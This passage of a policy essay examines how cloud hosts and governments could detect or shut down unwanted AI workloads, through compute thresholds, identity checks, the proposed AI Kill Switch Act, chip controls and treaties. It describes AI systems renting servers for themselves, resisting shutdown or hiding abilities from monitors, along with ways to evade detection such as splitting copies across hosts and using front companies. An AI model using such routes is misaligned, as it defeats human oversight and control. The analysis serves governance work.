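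Structuring, or splitting work among providers to stay under the threshold, is awkward for a company that trains a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data and work best in one cluster. Egan and Heim therefore expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it. But a customer who only runs copies of a finished model can split them among hosts with little loss, as under the November export rule. The 2023 scheme does not cover running models.

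A rough calculation shows how little a training threshold would catch. President Biden's 2023 order used $10^{26}$ operations. An H100 performs about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so sixteen of them, enough for one copy of a trillion-weight model, would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}$$

This is about 200 years, even at full speed. The table gives the time for larger numbers of copies, spread evenly over different numbers of hosts.

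| Copies | H100s | Hosts | Time until each host's share reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 200 years |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 1 | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 100 | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 323 | 6 years |

The scheme would quickly detect a customer who ran 10,000 copies at one host, but would take two years to detect the same customer if the copies were spread across a hundred hosts. Detecting a single copy within a month would require a threshold about 2,400 times lower, which would cover anyone who spends around $30,000 on chips, including many start-ups and university laboratories. A threshold high enough to exempt small firms will therefore also miss small unwanted workloads.

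Egan and Heim suggest, as a compromise, a light identity check for every customer and a thorough one for the largest. They add in a footnote that hosts should confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system can't rent more machines for itself. Such a rule would forbid American hosts to sell servers to agents without checking who the customer is. An agent could still find a person or a shell company to rent servers on its behalf.

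Hosts could also compare their customer lists. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the names that appear on both lists without revealing any others. Competitors who share information can violate antitrust law, but American authorities have said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats are unlikely to raise concerns, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for cloud companies. Comparing lists would expose a customer who used one company name at forty hosts, but would be much less effective against a customer who used forty companies with hidden owners. Aeza used such front companies to avoid sanctions for a time.

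### What a host may look at

Even a host that knows who its customer is may not know what the customer is running. Internet companies find known images of child sexual abuse by calculating a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and comparing it with the hashes of those images. A host could check customers' files in the same way for the published weights of a model it has agreed to refuse. This would catch careless customers, but changing a single number in the file would change an ordinary hash, and encryption would hide the file's contents.

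In the United States, a law that made hosts search for such files might also be unconstitutional. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not those that private companies make on their own initiative. Lu (2025) points out in *Compute Monitoring* that courts have allowed Google and Facebook to scan for abuse images because the companies chose to do it. Federal law requires them to report the images they find, but not to search for them. If a law forced hosts to search their customers' data, a court might treat the hosts as government agents, and their searches could then require a warrant.

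Lu expects that reports of how much computing a customer uses would survive a legal challenge. Courts have not protected the phone numbers people dial, because callers give them to the phone company, and usage figures are similar business records. Customers who encrypt their data have a much better claim to privacy, though courts have not settled the question for cloud computing.

The First Amendment adds another limit by restricting the government's power to make people speak. Lu thinks a host would probably have to hand over plain facts, such as a customer's name and the number of chips rented. An order to judge whether a model could be used maliciously is more doubtful, because it demands an opinion. An order to write software that breaks the host's own encryption would likely count as compelled speech.

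Egan and Heim's scheme mostly stays within these limits, since it relies on invoices and identity documents. But the limits leave hosts with little information about small workloads. A law can probably require a host to report that a customer is renting sixteen chips. To learn what those chips are doing, the host would usually need a complaint, an informer or the customer's agreement. It could make inspection a condition of service, although courts disagree about whether customers consent to a search by accepting terms that few of them read. Customers with something to hide could also avoid hosts that required inspection.

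### Orders to shut a system down

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system to be slowed down or stopped. They cited the recent hacking by OpenAI's agents as a reason, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026).

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), developers would have to be able to stop their system, cut off its users or suspend a particular account. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after one of four kinds of incident:

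- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. This process would be far faster than seeking the separate court orders that Vu and colleagues considered for Kiwi Farms, each of which could take months.

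The bill is a weak check on hosting mainly because it covers very few companies. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and the company must run it, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A neocloud that only rents out machines does none of this, so it would be exempt. A small company that sells access to someone else's published model would also be exempt. If it charged only the cost of the chips, it could run about 1,350 copies of a trillion-weight model before its annual revenue reached $500 million.

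A developer that has published its weights could obey an order completely, and every downloaded copy could still keep running. The bill requires Homeland Security to revise the definitions every year and to consider how developers make their weights available, so a later rule might partly close this gap by covering hosts. Such a rule would replace hundreds of separate decisions in the United States with one, but each host would still have to find out whether it was running the system.

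An order could also harm people who had done nothing wrong. A hospital that relied on the system, for example, would receive a warning where practicable, but only the company named in the order would have a right of appeal. The bill does require the department to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving essential operations to a backup or an earlier version. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917 (119th)* lists the bill as referred to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

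### Pressure on hosts abroad

A state can extend these duties abroad most simply by imposing them on its own companies wherever they operate. The United States could require Amazon to check customers in Jakarta as carefully as those in Virginia. By the earlier estimate, American companies and hosts on American soil together account for roughly three quarters of the world's computing capacity. But stricter checks might lead some customers to move to less regulated countries, so Heim and colleagues think their whole scheme depends on other countries adopting it.

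Foreign hosts still need chips, most of which come from American companies. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy but keep the threat of withholding chips in reserve. They also mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, to sell the best American chips only to buyers who accept minimum safety standards. Nvidia's sellers already require neoclouds to promise not to serve Chinese firms. The sellers could also require hosts to promise to check each customer's identity before serving them, and stop supplying any host that broke the promise.

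Cutting off new chips would restrain a host that wants to grow. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a host that started with 1% of it and could buy no more would have about 0.13% after three years. A host that needs only the sixteen chips it already has would lose nothing until they wore out.

Changes to chips could give governments or chip makers some control over them after the sale. One idea is to make a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away. This check would expose chips smuggled to Shenzhen. It would not have revealed that Tencent was using chips in Japan, because those chips were where they were supposed to be.

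A more powerful idea is to license chips for a fixed period, after which they stop working unless someone renews the licence. A government could then shut down a willing host within one licence period. But the millions of chips already in use lack this feature.

The strongest objection to expiring licences is that they would let one government shut down other countries' computers, and that someone might steal the means to do so. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected remote controls in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued publicly against adding them. A country that fears such a shutdown has a good reason to buy from Huawei, and the United States would then lose the influence it now has from supplying chips.

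### Agreements between states

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the world's AI computing, since companies from the two countries manage about 90% of it. The remaining 10%, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, would still be enough to run 100,000 copies of a trillion-weight model.

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary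 Scott Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

None of this obliges a host to refuse anyone, but the incident channel could become useful for getting unwanted systems removed. American officials could use it to ask China to remove a system running in a Chinese data centre, and Chinese officials could do the same for one in an American data centre, though neither government would have to agree.

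The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, also imposes no duty to refuse. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A shared alert could help a willing host refuse a system it might otherwise never learn was dangerous, but a host that ignored the alert would face no penalty.

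United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments on November 23 to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The framework cannot require anything of hosts until governments agree on its contents. In September, executives from six leading American AI companies accepted voluntary safety standards, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to BNN Bloomberg.

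In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is a model treaty, led by the United States and China, that would require states to move any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Most hosts would therefore have to give up control over where their machines are kept and accept outside scrutiny of what they run.

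One copy of a trillion-weight model could legally run on sixteen H100s outside the monitored sites, because that number is exactly at the limit. A lower limit would bring in many more small owners, and inspectors would struggle to find servers that draw only 20 kilowatts. But the treaty would make it very hard to run thousands of copies in secret, while the milder statements do nothing to prevent that.

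A treaty could also let members sell chips only to other members, as the Montreal Protocol limited trade with non-members. The more chip-making countries joined, the more a country would lose by staying out. The main difficulty is getting the first large countries to join. Governments could give up CFCs because substitutes were available, but the United States and China both regard advanced AI as a source of power, and joining would require them to open their own data centres to inspectors.

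### Wrongful refusals and concentrated power

Coordinated refusal makes it harder for both unwanted and harmless workloads to find a host. If three hosts decide separately and each wrongly refuses 1% of harmless customers at random, all three will refuse only one such customer in a million. If they share a blacklist with the same error rate, all three will refuse one in a hundred.

Most of the customers on such a list could be harmless. Suppose ten of a host's 100,000 customers are dangerous, and its checks catch nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The host then flags about 1,009 customers, about 1,000 of them harmless. An investigator can clear these customers by looking at each case, but a rule that makes every host refuse them at once would put some of them out of business before they were cleared.

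The companies that keep the list would gain power too. Google and Microsoft rent out computers and sell their own AI models, so they could use safety as an excuse to keep a rival off everybody's machines. Antitrust law is partly meant to prevent this, which is a reason to let hosts share facts about a customer but make each decide for itself whether to refuse. A refused customer should also be able to learn why and to appeal. But if each host decides for itself, some may accept a customer whom the others were right to refuse.

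Governments could misuse a joint refusal in the same way. In July 2026, after sudden export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, Brad Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan 2026, *Brad Smith*). Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority for his boycott of Anthropic. A law that let a department order all hosts to drop a customer could provide that authority, unless Congress limited such orders to specific dangers and let a court review them quickly.
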